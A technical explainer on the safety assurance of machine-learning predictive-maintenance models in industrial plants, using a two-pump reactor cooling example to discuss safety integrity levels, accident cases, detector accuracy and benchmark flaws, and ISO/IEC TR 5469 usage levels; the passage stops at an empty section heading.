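# Safety assurance of AI for predictive maintenance in industrial plants: safety cases, firebreaks and limits on autonomy

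## What do predictive-maintenance systems do in a plant, and how could they cause harm?

Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when data suggest that it will soon fail. The older methods, still common, are to repair a machine after it breaks or to service it on a fixed schedule whatever its condition. Many factories, power stations and water works now use machine learning to decide when a machine needs servicing. A program learns from past sensor readings how a healthy pump or transformer behaves and flags departures from that pattern. Most owners buy such a system to save money on stoppages and on parts thrown away too early. These systems also affect safety, because the machines often contain or control something dangerous and because a prediction, right or wrong, changes what people do to them.

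Functional safety is industry's long-established discipline for the devices that intervene when dangerous equipment malfunctions. Its software rules assume that engineers write programs to a specification, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that the mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

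### Two pumps and a reactor

In a hypothetical chemical plant, two chemicals flow into a reactor and combine, giving off heat that cooling water carries away. Two pumps, A and B, supply the water. Either can supply enough on its own, so one runs while the other stands by, and the operators swap them every few weeks. If the running pump stops, the control system starts the other. If both fail, the reactor heats up, the reaction speeds up, and the extra heat speeds it up further. Engineers call this a runaway.

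The plant has a high-temperature trip to protect against a runaway reaction, with its own temperature sensor, logic and valve. When the temperature passes a set limit, the trip shuts off the reactor's feed, which stops the supply of chemicals that produce the heat. A machine-learning model, which has no part in the trip, monitors the vibration of both pumps and advises the maintenance staff when to service them.

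A similar accident happened in December 2007, when a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, lost its cooling, probably because a water pipe was blocked or a valve failed. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) found that an unwanted second reaction began above 390°F (about 199°C), slightly above the normal production temperature. The reactor burst about ten minutes after the operators reported a cooling problem, and four employees died. The company was on its 175th batch and had come close to an accident several times before. A feed trip would do little to protect a batch reactor that already holds its full charge. Such a reactor needs another way to reach a safe state, and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives emergency cooling and injecting an inhibitor as examples.

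### One reading, from pump A to a work order

An accelerometer on the bearing housing of pump A measures vibration. Suppose the bearing has begun to wear, and the vibration has risen from its usual 2 millimetres per second to 4. The sensor turns the motion into a weak electrical signal. A transmitter then filters out noise, amplifies the signal and puts it into a standard form. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes this step for plant sensors in general. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT.

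The signal then reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a program written by engineers and drives motors and valves. This PLC has a fixed vibration alarm at 7 millimetres per second, so when the reading is 4, it only passes the value to the supervisory system. That system gathers data from many controllers, displays them in the control room and sends them to the historian, the plant's data archive, which stores each value with its time.

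Some detail is lost before the data reaches the control centre. NIST, the US standards institute, gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of the intervals at which a control centre collects data from its field devices. A damaged bearing vibrates hundreds or thousands of times a second. A value stored every five seconds therefore records how strongly the pump vibrated but not the pattern of vibration, which often identifies the fault. Plants that want the pattern install a separate vibration monitor beside the pump, which adds another device to the network.

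The model takes the reading of 4 millimetres per second from the historian and compares it with months of earlier values at the same flow and speed. The result is far enough from normal to produce a notice, which goes to the planning software on the business network. A planner looks at the trend and writes a work order to inspect the bearing of pump A within two weeks. The operators switch to pump B, and a technician isolates pump A and opens it. The model cannot control the pump directly, but its notice led to the pump being taken apart.

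Engineers place each of these stages on the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels from 0 (the machinery) to 5 (the company's offices). In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, issued guidance with seven partner agencies that lists AI uses for each level. The last column below follows that list.

| Level | What it holds | In the example | AI uses |
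|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Accelerometer on pump A | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Controller that starts and stops the pumps | Small pre-trained models, for instance for local anomaly detection |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems, operator screens | Control-room display | Early warning of equipment trouble |
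| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production management | Historian and the vibration model | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Planning software, work orders | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of exported data |

Predictive models mostly belong at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. A maintenance model usually works on archived data at level 3, two levels above anything that can start or stop a pump.

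### Detecting, diagnosing and predicting a fault

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) divides predictive maintenance into three tasks by the form of the answer. Anomaly detection gives a yes or no answer, such as whether pump A is vibrating abnormally for its load. Fault diagnosis picks a cause from a list, such as a worn bearing, a loose mounting or a damaged impeller (the spinning part that moves the water). Prognosis estimates the remaining useful life, such as about 40 more days for a bearing. In statistical terms, these tasks are binary classification, multiclass classification and regression, respectively.

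Research covers all three. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) applies machine learning to vibration data from underwater pumps. Cummins and colleagues reviewed 102 articles, in which anomaly detection was the most common task. One of the articles describes a diagnostic system in which one algorithm detects a fault and a second method ranks the measurements that led to the detection. The system's developers checked that ranking against the written reports on each fault.

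Anomaly detection, diagnosis and prognosis need different data. An anomaly detector can learn from normal operation alone. A diagnostic model needs labelled examples of every fault it has to identify, and a prognostic model needs records of machines that ran until they failed, which a well-maintained plant seldom has. Staff also use the outputs differently. They inspect a machine when a detector flags it as abnormal, but they may delay maintenance when a prognostic model predicts that the machine will last another forty days. If that estimate is too long, the machine can fail and cause harm while staff believe it is safe to wait.

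### What stands between a lost pump and an accident

In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, here the heat of the reaction. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. An example is shutting off the feed when the reactor gets too hot. The equipment that performs a safety function is called a safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as sensors, logic and final elements such as valves. Ordinary control works continuously to keep the reactor at its working temperature, while the safety instrumented system sits idle for months or years until it is needed.

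Engineers grade a safety function by how often it may fail when it has to act, and they call each such occasion a demand. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs) 1 to 4. For functions that act no more than about once a year, a SIL 1 function may fail on between one in ten and one in a hundred demands, and each higher level divides both figures by ten. A function that cuts risk by a factor of ten or less is below SIL 1, and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls it "sub-SIL".

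A short calculation shows how the pieces combine. Suppose the plant loses all cooling once in ten years. That is a plausible figure, since HSE does not let operators claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for a control system that is not safety-related. Suppose also that the trip is SIL 2 and fails once in 200 demands:

runaways per year = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 years.

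An alarm could also prompt an operator to shut the feed by hand. The regulator's typical figure for an operator failing to act correctly is one time in ten, and it expects one in a hundred at best, even with exceptional care over alarms and training. With the typical figure, adding the alarm brings the estimate to one runaway in 20,000 years.

The multiplication holds only if the alarm and the trip fail independently. If both use the same temperature sensor and it sticks, both fail. Plants therefore build several independent layers of protection. Some have no electronics, such as the relief valves and bunds (walls that contain a spill) that Hawkins' *An Introduction to Functional Safety* lists beside the safety instrumented system. A layer can also be too weak for the event. In November 2024, a runaway reaction at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, raised the pressure beyond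 what the relief system could handle, and the explosion killed two workers, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2026). British inspectors look for evidence that a site has assigned its safety functions to suitable layers. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for detailed inspection wherever a safety instrumented system is the only means of reducing a risk.

Safety systems have to be independent of the model too. A firebreak is a barrier that stops a model's error, failure or compromise from spreading to the control or safety systems. "Firebreak" is a descriptive term; the terms used in standards are "independence", "segregation" and "zones and conduits" (groups of devices and the controlled links between them). Older safety instrumented systems were physically separate from the control system. Some newer ones exchange data with it, as NIST points out, and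 in those systems the barrier depends on design and configuration.

The plant sets all this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. One claim in the reactor's safety case would be that cooling fails no more than once in ten years, and the evidence might include records of quarterly pump inspections. If the vibration model replaces those inspections, the evidence for the claim changes, even though nobody has altered the trip.

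### Five routes to harm

In a worked example about a generator, CISA and ASD's ACSC name one risk of faulty predictive maintenance: the plant might replace equipment too early. There are more risks for the reactor.

The simplest case is a missed fault. The bearing of pump A wears out, the model doesn't flag the wear, the pump seizes, and pump B fails to start. The plant is no worse off than it was without a model only if it kept its old checks. If technicians used to listen to the pumps every week, and the plant dropped that round when it bought the model, faults that the round would have caught are now missed. If cooling then fails once in two years instead of once in ten, the estimated runaway rate rises fivefold, to one in 4,000 years, even though the trip and the alarm are unchanged. HSE asks designers to consider this effect for any ordinary system whose failure can raise the demand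 rate, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text uses a change in demand rate as its example of an AI system's indirect impact on a safety function.

After a false alarm, the technician opens pump A, finds a sound bearing and closes the pump again. The reactor depends on pump B alone during this work, and the reassembled pump can fail from a new fault, such as a misaligned shaft. The work can also hurt people directly. At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, in October 2024, contract workers opened the wrong flange, about five feet from the right one, on a pipe full of pressurised hydrogen sulfide. More than 27,000 pounds of the gas escaped and two workers died, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026). That job did not result from a false alarm, but the investigators also found that releases from opening the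 wrong equipment are common in the chemical and refining industries, so each needless work order on hazardous piping adds a small chance of another such release.

A prognosis can also be too optimistic. If the model predicts that the bearing will last ninety days, the planner may move the repair to the next shutdown, but the bearing may fail after thirty. The fire that closed Heathrow Airport in March 2025 shows the harm a missed repair can do, although people and procedures were at fault and no model was involved. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, an oil sample taken in July 2018 showed raised moisture in a high-voltage connection on a transformer. The owner's guidance treated such a reading as a sign of imminent failure and called for replacement. The reading went into the database, but nobody acted on it. In 2022 the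 owner put off basic maintenance on the same transformer.

The measurement at North Hyde was correct. The failure came between the reading and the work order, where a more accurate model would not have helped. The incident is hardly an argument against sensors, since NESO recommends that owners consider continuous monitoring of critical equipment. It also shows that one fire can disable both a machine and its spare. The fire damaged the neighbouring transformer, whose protection then switched off both it and the standby, and 71,655 customers lost power. Pumps A and B could also be lost together if they stand side by side in one pump house.

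In the cases so far, a person decides whether to act on the model's output. If the model can control equipment directly, a wrong command takes effect without anyone reviewing it. Suppose the plant lets the model stop a pump that it predicts is about to fail. Pump B is dismantled in the workshop, so pump A is providing all the cooling. The accelerometer on pump A works loose, and the model classifies the rattle as a failing bearing and stops the pump. Cooling ends within seconds. A planner who received the same wrong prediction might have noticed that pump B was out of service.

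The last route is the network connection itself, which can cause harm even when the connected computer only monitors the plant. In March 2008 an engineer updated the software on a business-network computer that collected diagnostic data from a control system at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs and shut the unit down for 48 hours. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports the plant operator's statement that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the plant was never in danger. Technicians at the plant knew that data flowed both ways between the two networks, but the engineer did not know that the update would synchronise data between them.

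A maintenance model needs the same kind of link, from the pumps to the historian and often on to a vendor's cloud service, and an intruder can use it too. According to IBM, half of 2025 security incidents across OT and IT began with unauthorised outside access. A missed fault, a false alarm, a postponed repair or a wrong command to a pump makes the trip act more often but leaves it in working order, whereas an intruder may be able to reach the trip itself through the network. Disabling the trip and blanking the operator's alarm removes both factors from the calculation, so one loss of cooling in ten years becomes one runaway in ten years, or more if the intruder causes the loss of cooling instead of waiting for a pump to fail.

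## How accurate are anomaly detectors and failure predictors on real equipment?

The safety of the reactor depends partly on how often the vibration model misses a worn bearing and how often it sends a technician to open a pump that has no fault. Published figures vary widely. Models that diagnose faults in laboratory bearings usually score above 98%. *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance of Spare Parts for Smart Manufacturing* (Have and Niloofar, 2025) describes a model at a company that runs injection moulds. For one type of component, it caught only a third of those that needed maintenance within 49 production days. Much of the difference comes from how researchers build and score their tests.

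### How the models work

An anomaly detector needs a description of normal operation, which engineers can write from the plant's design or a program can learn from data. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Junejo and colleagues, 2022) describes a water-treatment plant where the vendor's specification let a tank hold up to 1,100 litres, but the practical limit in the recorded data was 900. A detector that followed the specification would accept 1,000 litres as normal, while one that learned from the data would flag it. However, a learned description is limited to what happened while the plant was recording.

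Older methods, such as fixed thresholds and control charts, check one sensor at a time. *Triplet Feature Fusion for Equipment Anomaly Prediction* (2026) notes that they are easy to interpret but ignore how readings from different sensors vary together. That matters for pump A, where a vibration of 4 millimetres per second might be normal at full flow but alarming at half flow. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the readings usually vary together and measures how far a new reading lies from them. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags a reading as suspect if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

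An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on periods when the equipment was healthy, so they rebuild healthy patterns well and others badly. The anomaly score is the gap between the real reading and the rebuilt one. For pump A, the network might rebuild a vibration of 2.1 from the pattern of flow, speed and bearing temperature when the sensor reads 4.

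Roelofs and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, so about 1% of healthy readings exceed it by design. With a reading every ten minutes, that means more than one false flag a day. They therefore added a counter that goes up by one for each abnormal reading and down by one for each normal reading. Their preferred version raised an alarm when the counter reached 12 or 19, depending on the equipment's manufacturer, which takes at least two or three hours of abnormal readings.

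Fault classifiers learn from labelled examples. A pit in a bearing's inner ring, outer ring or balls produces vibration pulses at a rate engineers can calculate from the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry. Some classifiers use the strength of the vibration at those rates as input, and others learn directly from the raw signal. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) gave their classifier a separate yes-or-no output for each fault, because a bearing can have two faults at once.

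Remaining-life models are often scored by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. If the exact number of days is too hard to predict, the model can be built to predict a time band instead. How far ahead a model predicts also limits what staff can do with the answer. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) compares warnings 5, 15 and 30 minutes ahead, which give staff enough time to switch to a standby pump but not to get a new bearing.

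### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

Recall is the share of real faults that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to real faults. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the detector flags.

Suppose a company has 500 pumps, of which 10 will fail within 30 days. Its detector catches 90% of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. It therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 25 false ones (5% of 490), so only about 27% of its alarms are right. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, there are about 5 false alarms and the precision rises to about 65%. In general:

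precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of pumps about to fail, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The rarer the failures, the lower the precision. If only one of the 500 pumps were about to fail, fewer than 4% of the alarms from the 5% detector would be right.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, does not show this problem. The detector with the 5% false-alarm rate classifies about 95% of the pumps correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 98% correctly but miss every failure.

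Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more faults, and the best compromise depends on what each mistake costs. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses $25,000 for a missed failure and $500 for a false alarm as representative costs for computer-controlled machine tools. At those rates, the mistakes of the 5% detector cost about $37,000 a month. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 1% but also cut recall to 70%, three missed failures and five false alarms would cost about $77,500. An owner who considered only money would therefore keep the 5% detector, even though nearly three in four of its alarms are false. These figures leave out the danger of opening hazardous pipework unnecessarily and the chance that operators will start to ignore the alarms.

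A false-alarm rate also means little unless we know how often the detector makes a decision. The detector in the pump example makes one decision per pump per month. A detector that judges a new reading every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely (2026) calculates in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that such a detector would produce about three false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1% and about 29 at a rate of 1%.

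Many studies report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how rare faults are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision in a plant where few machines fail.

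### Results from working equipment

Have and Niloofar started with 64,020 maintenance records from 9,157 injection moulds, covering April 2011 to March 2024. They studied two parts that wear out, gate bushes and centre units, which left 981 and 605 usable cases. They first tried to predict how many times a mould would be used before its next maintenance. The actual number ranged from a few hundred to more than three million, and the best R² was 0.15 for gate bushes and 0.18 for centre units. The average error was about 60 production days.

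They then had the model assign each part to one of four time bands. On the test data it was right about 69% of the time for both parts. In cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing on different portions of the data, average accuracy was only 51% for gate bushes and 55% for centre units. Always choosing the most common band would have been right for about 38% of the gate bushes. For parts due within 49 days, recall was 0.66 for gate bushes and 0.33 for centre units, with precision of 0.82 and 0.88. Have and Niloofar emphasise the precision because needless spare parts are expensive. A plant that used such a model to prevent failures would have more reason to worry about recall, since the model placed two in three of the centre units due within 49 days in a later band. The model had no sensor data, and staff had logged cleaning jobs alongside repairs, so vibration measurements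 might well have given a better result.

Roelofs and colleagues found that sensors gave useful early warning of faults in district-heating substations, which transfer heat from a shared network to buildings, even with only one reading every ten minutes. Using data from 93 substations, they tested their models on 55 faults that customers had reported and on 65 fault-free weeks. The preferred model flagged 60% of the faults before the customer called, on average 3.9 days ahead, with a precision of 0.92.

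Precision would be lower in daily use, as Roelofs and colleagues warn, because almost half of their test cases were faults. Their figures correspond to 33 faults caught and about 3 false alarms in the 65 healthy weeks, a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. If one week in fifty led up to a fault, as in the pump example, about one alarm in five would be correct. The models were better at detecting faults than at tracing their causes. When a charging pump failed in one substation, they raised the alarm about ten hours before the customer did, but the method for tracing the cause pointed mainly to the temperature of a storage tank.

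*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) states that existing monitoring systems find most faults, but that fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. Analysts at two process companies in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier wanted fewer false alarms, especially from faulty cables and sensors. Löwenmark and colleagues built an assistant that uses a large language model and retrieves similar past cases. Early results were encouraging, but the evaluation involved only one experienced analyst.

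Some operators deliberately accept lower recall. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a failure predictor that ran for a month on a live cluster of more than 10,000 graphics processors. Each alert led to substantial work, such as moving computing jobs and inspecting hardware, so the team chose the threshold that gave the highest precision while keeping recall above a minimum. The total number of failures was confidential, so they published the precision but not the recall, and outsiders cannot tell how many failures the system missed. The threshold also mattered greatly in a test with the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) reports a good balance at thresholds between 7.5 and 9, within a tested range of 1.5 to 10.5, and warns that a poor choice can produce too many false alarms.

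### From simulators to real plants

Several recent studies ran the same methods on simulated and real processes. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test loop that uses liquid sodium to carry heat. Blakely added artificial disturbances of the same design to both datasets and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The best classical statistical detector caught every altered reading, to two decimal places, in six of seven disturbances on the simulator and seven of nine on the real loop. The neural networks caught about 90% or more in two of the simulated disturbances but at most 12% in any disturbance on the real loop. Even the classical detectors dropped from 100% to 6% on one disturbance, an oscillation in the flow.

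The comparison covers only two processes, so it cannot prove that simulation caused the gap. Blakely also kept every detector at one setting. The sodium loop ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start, stop or change product. Other studies have found a similar gap, however. Blakely summarises a June 2026 benchmark in which Hartung and colleagues ran thirty methods on the same simulator and on two pilot plants. Scores on the real plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports very poor preliminary results on a real plant from methods that had done well on simulated data. Cooling-water pumps that run steadily for weeks resemble the sodium loop, so a simple statistical detector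 is a sensible first choice for pumps A and B.

Time-series foundation models, a newer option, are large networks trained in advance on many kinds of data so that a plant can use them with little or no further training. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) compared three of them with small models trained on each task. On 100 simulated jet engines, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the foundation model MOMENT reached 0.73. On recordings of pumps with factory noise, a classical method scored 0.69 and MOMENT scored 0.55, little better than guessing. MOMENT also took about 45 times as long to process a single input.

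Google's TimesFM had the lowest error of all the models when forecasting the electricity use of buildings, but its advantage nearly disappeared when Wen and Chen used the forecasts to find artificial faults. They used all the foundation models without further training, so their results do not rule out the claim in *Triplet Feature Fusion* that such models transfer well between fields after minimal fine-tuning.

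### Why benchmark scores run high

Real failures are scarce even in large datasets. The wind-turbine dataset in *CARE to Compare* (2024) covers 89 years of operation across 36 turbines but contains only 44 labelled periods that led up to faults. The paper also notes that many publications highlight a couple of successful cases. More data does not necessarily mean more labels. *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering* (2026) describes control-system records full of outliers and temporary states that nobody has labelled as faulty or harmless.

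Researchers often create faults deliberately. One of the most popular bearing datasets comes from Case Western Reserve University, where experimenters used electric sparks to cut defects of set sizes into bearings. *TPA-AD* (2026) notes that the healthy and faulty signals in this dataset differ clearly. Wear that develops over months in a working pump may be much harder to distinguish from healthy operation.

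Leakage, where the test data contain clues that the model would not have in real use, raises scores further. Each bearing vibrates slightly differently, so if recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training and the test data, the model can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault. Vieira and colleagues measured the effect by training a model and then changing only the test data. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, with the raw vibration signal as input.

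| Dataset | Only new bearings in the test | Test includes bearings from training | Test uses later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 87 | 90 | 100 |
| Paderborn University | 54 | 87 | 99 |
| Case Western Reserve | 63 | 100 | 100 |

Plants replace worn bearings, so the column for new bearings is the closest to real use, but few researchers test that way. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Nearly all reported results above 97%, but none described keeping each bearing's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Earlier reviews had found the same fault in most of the literature since 2008, and the practice has changed little despite their warnings.

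In tests without leakage, at 90% recall, the best model for the Ottawa data wrongly flagged between 7% and 9% of cases for three of the four fault types, close to the 5% in the pump example. On the Case Western data, the false-alarm rate in these tests was between 27% and 42%. A rate of 27% in the fleet of 500 pumps would produce about 130 false alarms alongside the 9 true ones. Vieira and colleagues' rates apply to short pieces of signal. Averaging many pieces from one pump would remove some random errors, but not those caused by the individual characteristics of its bearing. Scores improved on all three datasets when the model trained on more bearings, so the number of different machines in the training data is more informative than the hours of recording.

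Lenient scoring can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a fault lasts for 1,000 readings and the detector flags just one of them. Point adjustment, a scoring rule that was standard for years, counts all 1,000 as detected. A detector that raises alarms at random will flag at least one reading in most long faults. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which random scores beat every leading model on two water-system testbeds under this rule.

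Researchers have since proposed stricter measures, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with detectors that had no skill. A random detector given one attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the data series. When only the best of 41 attempts was reported, it came that close on 98% of the series in the main benchmark under one popular measure. Measures that plot precision against recall were mostly resistant to this selection. The field still has no universally accepted standard, according to *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026).

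Faults or attacks may also differ from those in a model's training data. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99% for systems that detect intruders in industrial networks. When Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, trained such systems without one type of attack and then tested them on it, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types.

Training only on normal data avoids that dependence. Blakely's detectors were trained this way and caught many disturbances, but they missed some kinds of fault. One detector measured how quickly readings changed. It could not detect a constant sensor error, which leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged, and it rated a sensor stuck at one value as less anomalous than a healthy one. PCA, which compares the levels of the readings, separated the stuck sensor from normal data perfectly.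 A plant gains more from two detectors that measure different things than from two of the same kind.

An intruder may also shape the data so that a detector flags nothing unusual. None of Blakely's disturbances adapted to the detector, yet one of them still went undetected by every detector on both processes. Blakely warns that the detection rates do not measure how well the detectors would perform against an intruder who does adapt.

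### When normal operation changes

A detector can also become less accurate after installation because the equipment changes, which engineers call drift. Suppose technicians fit a new bearing to pump A and the pump's usual vibration falls from 2 millimetres per second to 1.5. A new fault then raises it to 2.5. That is two-thirds above the new normal level but only a quarter above the old one, so a model that still expects the old level may miss the fault. Process changes can also cause false alarms. If the plant increases the cooling flow and a healthy pump's vibration rises to 3, the model may raise false alarms until someone retrains it.

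*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) distinguishes three causes of missed attacks: an outdated model of normal operation, signals that barely differ from normal, and badly chosen scores or thresholds. Retraining on new data corrects an outdated model but will not make a faint signal stronger.

Roelofs and colleagues trained their model only on data recorded after any repair or earlier fault that had changed a substation's behaviour. This kept old behaviour out of the model but left it with a short history. In one substation, a pressure regulator failed in April, and all three versions of the model detected the problem three or four days before the customer complained. After the repair, the anomaly scores from two versions fell back towards normal, but those from the third, which took the date into account, kept rising. Roelofs and colleagues think this version had too little training data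 to recognise an ordinary change of season.

A fault that is present during training becomes part of the model's baseline for normal operation. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of an outdoor temperature sensor that installers put in the wrong place, which the model will miss because the sensor's readings never depart from that baseline. Frequent retraining could similarly hide slow wear in pump A, since each new version of the model would treat slightly more vibration as normal. The fixed alarm at 7 millimetres per second in the pump's controller guards against this, provided that retraining cannot change it.

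A detector that has seen only steady running will flag start-ups and shutdowns as faults, so Blakely trained on the loop's whole history. But that history contained no start-ups or shutdowns, so the results don't show how the detectors would handle one.

### What uncertainty estimates can guarantee

A prediction that a bearing will last 90 days is more useful with a margin of error. Part of the uncertainty is random, because identical bearings under the same load wear out at different times. The rest comes from the model, and is greatest for machines and faults that were rare in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) describes a network that estimates the random part along with the remaining life. On simulated jet engines, it flagged 24 of the 25 that needed maintenance and raised 3 false alarms. The paper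 says this demonstrates excellent safety characteristics, but with only 25 engines needing maintenance, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. Those 25 were a quarter of the engines tested. If only 2% had needed maintenance, the same error rates would mean that about one alarm in three was correct.

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty comes with no guarantee. The estimate depends on the same training data as the prediction, so the network can give a narrow range and still be wrong about a fault that was not in that data. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does offer a guarantee under certain conditions. Engineers set aside some machines whose failure dates they know and record how far the model overestimated the life of each. Suppose the largest overestimate among 19 pumps was 35 days. If the model predicts that the next pump will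 last 90 days, the engineers subtract 35 and plan for 55. If that pump comes from the same population as the 19, the chance that it fails before day 55 is at most 5%.

The method needs real failures, which are scarce. With n known failures, the strongest possible guarantee is n/(n + 1), so a 95% guarantee requires 19 failures and a 99% guarantee requires 99. The 44 labelled faults in the wind-turbine dataset could support a guarantee of about 98% at most, and only if the faults were similar enough to treat as one population.

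The guarantee also holds on average across all pumps, not for each kind of pump. If 5 pumps in 100 have misaligned shafts, the method could be wrong about all 5, right about the other 95, and still meet its 95% guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds once a repair or process change makes the pumps differ from those the engineers set aside. A safety case that relied on the 55-day figure for pump A would therefore need evidence that the pump still resembled the 19 set aside.

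## When does a maintenance model count as safety-related?

In engineering terms, a maintenance model is safety-related if its output or its failure can affect a safety function. The answer determines how much evidence a plant needs before relying on the model, and whether it can use some kinds of model. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a scheme for deciding, which grades an AI component by what it does (its usage level) and how thoroughly engineers can check it (its technology class). European law has its own tests, which sometimes give a different answer for the same model.

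### Usage levels and technology classes

The six usage levels describe how close the AI is to a safety function. The definitions below paraphrase the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. In the examples, the safety system is the reactor's high-temperature trip.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to shut off the feed |
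| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model checks the trip's temperature sensor for faults |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the trip's logic |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for the trip |
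| C | Has no part in a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A model changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Has no part in a safety function and no effect on one, thanks to segregation and behaviour control | A model on a separate network predicts failures of the office air conditioning |

The technology class depends on whether engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs. For class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology. For class II, those standards cover part of the work, and engineers can identify further methods, such as additional testing, to cover the rest. For class III, the standards are not enough, and no known methods cover what they leave out.

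One model can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software, which engineers can review as class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A model is easier to keep out of class III if it is based on known physics. For example, a program that measures vibration at frequencies calculated from a bearing's geometry has a scientific basis that a reviewer can check, while an autoencoder trained on months of flow, speed and temperature readings has a weaker one.

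The technical report then combines levels and classes in a table. At levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional requirements that vary with the level. For class III at these levels, no sufficient methods were known when ISO and IEC published the report in 2024. At level D, the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards are enough for all three classes.

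The step from level C to level D is therefore the largest in the scheme. A deep network with no recognised route to acceptance at level C is acceptable unchanged at level D if the plant can show that it does not affect the safety function. This gives suppliers and plant owners a reason to argue for level D, so a reviewer should examine the evidence for it closely.

Models at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, while level D models may continue to learn in operation. The technical report warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Restricting learning to development is awkward for the pumps, because a detector needs retraining when the equipment or the process changes. At level C, the plant can still train a replacement offline, test it and install it as a new version.

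None of this is compulsory. The technical report presents its scheme as an example and gives information and advice, whereas a standard would set requirements.

### Four versions of the pump model

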